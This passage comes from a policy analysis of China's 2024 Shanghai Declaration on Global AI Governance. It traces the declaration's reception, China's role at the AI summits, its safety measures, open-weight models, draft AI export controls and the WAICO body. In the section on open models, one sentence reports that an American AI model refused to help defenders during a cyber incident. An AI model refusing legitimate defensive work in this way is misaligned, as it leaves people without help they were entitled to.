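Some of the declaration's wording reappears in later plans, including phrases that are not in the 2023 Initiative. Like the declaration, the 2025 Action Plan calls the UN the "main channel" and promises to "reduce and remove technology barriers". The September 2024 plan has a clause on sharing practices in testing, certification and regulation that closely matches the declaration's. Both plans support a free and orderly flow of data in accordance with the law. The overlap shows that the declaration was a reliable guide to positions China would continue to take. It doesn't prove that later drafters worked from the declaration, because the same ministries may have supplied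 the same phrases each time.

### China at other countries' summits

China has also taken part in the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley, where it had to respond to texts that other governments drafted. It joined the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, weeks after Xi announced the Initiative. Chinese officials attended the ministers' meeting at the Seoul summit in May 2024, but China did not join the ministers' statement. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed the voluntary safety commitments for frontier AI developers. The Shanghai Declaration came out six weeks after the Seoul summit.

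At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China signed the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. Chinese institutions also introduced the China AI Safety and Development Association there. According to Concordia AI, this coalition presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. At the New Delhi summit a year later, China and the United States both endorsed the closing declaration.

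Yao and colleagues argue that the Paris and New Delhi summits played down safety in favour of development, innovation and investment, and they present this as a Western retreat. That is only partly fair, because India is not a Western country and China had itself been asking for more attention to development since 2023.

At the Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summits, China roughly followed a pattern of signing texts about development and avoiding those about extreme risk. Bletchley was an exception, because China accepted its declaration even though it contained the starkest warning of the four. The pattern is clearer in the general statements from the Shanghai conference, which did not address frontier AI until 2026.

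## How have observers judged it, and does the record bear them out?

Few outside observers have written more than a sentence or two about the Shanghai Declaration. The two fullest assessments, by Huw Roberts of the Oxford Internet Institute and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, both appeared on the policy website East Asia Forum in September 2024. Roberts thought the text mattered little by itself and doubted China's claims of inclusiveness, while Cai found it concrete and open to everyone. Some of what they wrote can now be checked against more than two years of later events.

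### Roberts and Cai

Roberts writes that the declaration offers little detail beyond a general emphasis on safety and inclusive cooperation, and that in isolation "it carries little significance". Its interest lies in the wider policy that began with Xi Jinping's 2023 initiative. Several commentators saw that policy as a sign of strength, since China is a leading developer and regulator of AI. Roberts accepts part of this but thinks the policy was mainly a reaction to two setbacks:

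- Western states had led most of the international work on AI principles, at bodies such as the OECD and the G7, sometimes with the intention of excluding China.
- The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 caught Chinese policymakers off guard. They saw a threat to political stability, banned it and imposed a strict approval process on Chinese chatbots. ChatGPT also made AI governance a priority for world leaders, so China risked being left out of talks that were now moving quickly.

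Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, also emphasise China's fear of isolation. They point to American chip controls and to cooperation among Western governments in the name of "democratic values". They describe a loss of confidence among Chinese scholars, who before 2022 tended to rate China as level with the United States in AI but later called China a "world leading follower".

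Roberts's sharpest criticism is that China's actions do not match its rhetoric about inclusion. China has mostly built partnerships to counter Western dominance, through groups such as BRICS and the G77. Its refusal to sign at Seoul could suggest that it is reluctant to join efforts that neither it nor the UN leads. Roberts considers this reluctance dangerous because the UN is often gridlocked and poorly suited to many technical questions about AI.

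Cai reads the declaration and the 2023 initiative as a general framework, with separate Chinese position papers on AI ethics and military AI providing the detail. On that reading, the declaration's omission of military AI matters less. Cai credits the declaration with "concrete strategies" for cooperation and lists testing by risk level among the solutions China offers the world. Cai also finds China's position largely consistent with the Bletchley Declaration, especially on international cooperation, and says China's documents do not limit cooperation to "membership".

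The declaration is hard to call "concrete" because it has no deadlines, budget or responsible institution. The claim about Bletchley holds for cooperation but not for the most advanced models, which the Shanghai text never mentions. The lack of a membership test proves little, because the declaration created nothing that a country could join.

Cai also acknowledges China's weaknesses, putting it about ten months behind the United States in basic breakthroughs on large language models. Cai writes that China has long lagged in building international mechanisms and has no equivalent of NATO or the Quad, the security grouping of the United States, Japan, India and Australia. Roberts and Cai therefore agree that China lacked influential AI institutions of its own in 2024.

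### Shorter verdicts and omissions

Concordia AI covered the declaration in one sentence of its review of 2024, writing that it advocates preventing the misuse of AI for hacking and by terrorists. These are among the declaration's most specific safety clauses, so the choice makes sense for an organisation that works on AI safety. The sentence leaves out development, the declaration's largest subject.

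Kong (2025), in *China's Perspectives on Global AI Governance*, a brief from the National University of Singapore, describes the declaration and the 2023 initiative as efforts to promote inclusive cooperation and the UN's role. Kong also explains China's position at Seoul more sympathetically, saying that China thought the proposed framework left out its own views and those of developing countries. *2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, calls the declaration a "further refinement and implementation" of the initiative, much as Cai does.

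Some press reports exaggerated how much agreement lay behind the declaration. CDO Magazine's *All About Shanghai’s Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) calls it an "agreement" but also states that Shanghai's government issued it. New Atlas' *World AI Conference* (2024) correctly describes it as a Chinese document, but its headline says that the "USA and China agree". No account of the conference records an American endorsement.

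Several specialists left out the declaration. Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) describes the 2024 Shanghai conference as the largest platform yet for AI safety in China and covers the speeches and a report by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but not the declaration. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compares fifteen prominent AI governance instruments and institutions, including the 2023 initiative and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, but not the Shanghai one. These omissions are weak evidence, but they fit Roberts's low estimate of the declaration better than Cai's higher one.

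Three other recent assessments concern China's wider policy and should not be read as verdicts on the declaration:

- MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is the most hopeful. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, collects Chinese statements in favour of cooperation. The memo is a case for engagement, and it does not weigh those statements against China's conduct.
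- Basu (2026), in *China’s Pivot on Global AI*, is the most critical. Basu argues that China wants global rules to reflect its own authoritarian ones, and warns that a Chinese language model might censor material on the right to protest wherever people use it.
- DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of short comments on the 2026 Shanghai conference, contains a range of views. Most contributors saw a more serious Chinese interest in safety but were unsure what would come of it.

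### Has China acted on safety?

Chinese institutions have gone beyond the declaration in identifying the dangers of advanced AI, but they have made less progress in requiring companies to deal with them.

On 9 September 2024 TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, published an AI Safety Governance Framework. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* explains that the framework separates risks inherent in models, data and systems from those that arise when people use AI. The framework names biological weapons, cyberattacks and a possible future loss of control, which addresses two of the declaration's main gaps. However, few of its technical measures address these dangers, and it is not a formal standard.

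Local governments also created two research bodies, an AI Safety and Governance Laboratory in Shanghai on 8 July 2024 and an Institute for AI Safety and Governance in Beijing on 3 September. By early 2025 Concordia AI had seen no news of activity at the Shanghai body. The separate Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose governance centre is a partner in the new Shanghai body, has done more. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, and they tested Chinese and foreign models against it.

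In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, also agreed to a set of AI Safety Commitments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was absent when companies renewed the pledge at the 2025 Shanghai conference. It also found that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the international commitments at Seoul had fulfilled them, though compliance was patchy in other countries too.

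China's 2023 registration rules give the government a binding way to block a model. The developer must test it on a bank of questions and give regulators access to it, and both provincial and national authorities must approve it. But these checks predate the declaration and focus on political content, discrimination and commercial violations. A general AI law has made slow progress. In July 2024 an official in China's legislature signalled that lawmakers would move gradually and might rely on existing regulations or minor legislation.

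Two contributors to Asia Society's report on the 2026 conference differ on what has changed since. Alvin Wang Graylin found that Chinese labs generally treat safety as compliance with government rules and give little priority to loss of control. Several people told Graylin that American chip controls make this worse by leaving labs with less computing power for testing. Paul Triolo was more impressed, describing a growing network in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory builds tools for testing models while institutes in Beijing work out which risks to test for.

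These accounts are compatible, because China can become better at testing models without requiring developers to have theirs tested. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has legal authority to demand access to other companies' models before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' decisions. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it is not an independent judge of its competitors.

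Xi's speech at the 2026 conference may lead to stricter rules. In the DigiChina forum, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies said it contained Xi's first known mention of "loss of control" (失控) as a risk specific to AI. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected more testing before release. But Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group said China still placed only "modest requirements" on foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which developers build other products.

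### Open models and the draft export controls

China's best evidence of openness is its open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for others to download, modify and run. This is close to what the declaration promises on sharing research resources and transferring technology. Companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have given developers abroad capable systems that they can adapt without continuing to depend on the supplier. Kristy Loke, another contributor to the Asia Society report, cites a cyber incident at the American company Hugging Face, in which defenders used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 after an American model had refused to help.

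The motives for publishing model weights are partly commercial. Lab leaders told Graylin in July 2026 that they faced no government pressure to stop, and described Alibaba's decision to keep some models closed as a business choice. Schaefer argues that open models also give China a chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. In her view, openness is discouraged because frontier models are expensive to train and become more dangerous to release as they improve.

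On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) sets out the limits of the draft:

- It covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces.
- It exempts technology that open-source releases or published papers have already made public.
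- Open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process.

The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

Under the draft's exemptions, a university in Kenya could keep using a Chinese model it had already downloaded, and a Kenyan business could still pay for a restricted one through an app. But a Chinese company would probably need Beijing's permission to install a restricted model on the Kenyan government's own servers. The draft therefore protects access to Chinese AI services better than it protects the technology transfer that the declaration promised. Customers who can only use a model remotely also depend on the supplier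 to keep it available.

A control meant to stop misuse does not necessarily contradict the declaration, which also calls for keeping AI away from terrorists and criminals. But the United States also justifies its chip controls on security grounds, and China rejects those controls as barriers to development. If China adopts the draft, its officials will find it harder to argue that security is a poor reason for restricting technology. The effect on openness will depend on the final list and on how often the ministry refuses a licence, neither of which is known yet.

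### Is China's approach inclusive?

Since the declaration had no members, WAICO is a better test of China's claim to include everyone. Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, studied its proposed design in June 2026, a month before the first countries signed. They scored each of their fifteen cases from 0 to 1 on how strongly it emphasised several principles, and combined five of the scores into an index:

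orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A high score means that an institution puts sovereignty and development first, and a negative score means that it puts rights and safety first. A separate score measures how open each institution's membership is, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a universal body.

| Case | Orientation | Breadth of membership | Emphasis on development (0–2) |
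|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 2 |
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Bletchley Declaration | −1.0 | 0.60 | 0 |

These scores support Cai on openness, since China's proposals set no political conditions for taking part, but they count against Cai's claim that China's position is largely consistent with Bletchley. The researchers based the scores on their own judgements, and those for WAICO and the initiative reflect stated aims more than conduct.

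The membership record is mixed. Besides Brazil and Indonesia, the full list of founders in Lingua Sinica, a publication that follows Chinese media, includes Kenya, Malaysia, Senegal and South Africa. Six of the 29 founders belong to BRICS, which fits Roberts's description of China's partnerships, but India is not a founder. No founder belongs to the OECD. Rich democracies may have stayed away by choice, so their absence does not prove that China excluded them. Qiao-Franco and van Beek had already noted that few senior Western officials attended the 2024 conference.

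Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed the new institutions China proposed. The signatures two months later made that judgement out of date, but Basu's broader point may still hold. Countries can sign up for training and cheap technology without accepting China's views on state control, and many also value human rights safeguards. There is clearly demand for what China is offering. In more than 1,500 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, governments gave priority to capacity-building, while most non-government groups put safety first, according to Graylin.

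Events have weakened the case for Roberts's suspicion about summits that neither China nor the UN leads. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, observes that China did not rule out future participation when it declined to sign at Seoul. China's later support for the Paris and New Delhi texts bears that out, but both texts suited China better than Seoul's did, so its support doesn't show that it would accept strict safety commitments drafted by others.

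Roberts's complaint about rhetoric remains stronger where inclusion conflicts with China's political interests. Johanna Costigan, in the DigiChina forum, gives the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model from its own government data, traditional Chinese characters and Taiwanese ethnic minority languages. Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that project, despite its calls for respect for other cultures.

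WAICO also partly fixes the weakness Cai admitted. Guey and colleagues gave its proposed design only one point out of five for institutional machinery, which they defined as a charter, secretariat, budget, voting rules and defined membership. The agreement signed in July has since supplied some of these.

### Did the declaration cause any of this?

There is no good evidence that the declaration caused the measures that came after it. The clearest example is the September 2024 safety framework, which TC260 published to implement the 2023 initiative, not the declaration. Qiao-Franco and van Beek think the committee wrote the framework partly for foreign readers, since it also published an English version, which is unusual.

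The Communist Party's Third Plenum, which called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", opened on 15 July, eleven days after Chen Jining released the declaration. That left very little time for the text to influence a major Party decision. Sheehan traces the Party's interest to Chinese scientists. In 2021 Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper warning that self-improving AI would be catastrophic without sufficient countermeasures, and an expert committee under the science ministry called for AI to remain under human control. More senior scientists spoke out after ChatGPT appeared, and Xi's 2023 initiative adopted the demand for human control. The declaration left that demand out, so it is an unlikely source for the safety measures that followed.

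Another explanation is China's changing technological position. Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that policy cycles between control and growth, depending on how China sees its technology and economy relative to others. Lu applies similar reasoning to 2026, arguing that officials saw the safety of foundation models as a distant problem when Chinese models lagged, and began to take it more seriously as those models approached the frontier. This could also help explain the draft export controls, since a country with more advanced technology has more to protect.

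The companies' December 2024 pledge fits the declaration's call for industry self-discipline, but AI Frontiers found that the pledge closely mirrors the Seoul commitments, which predate the declaration.

The Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory is the best candidate for a direct effect of the declaration. City government departments founded it four days after Shanghai's Party secretary presented the declaration, and it covers the same subject. But officials must have planned the laboratory before the conference, and Concordia AI does not connect it to the declaration in its accounts. The city may simply have timed both announcements to benefit from the attention the conference brought.
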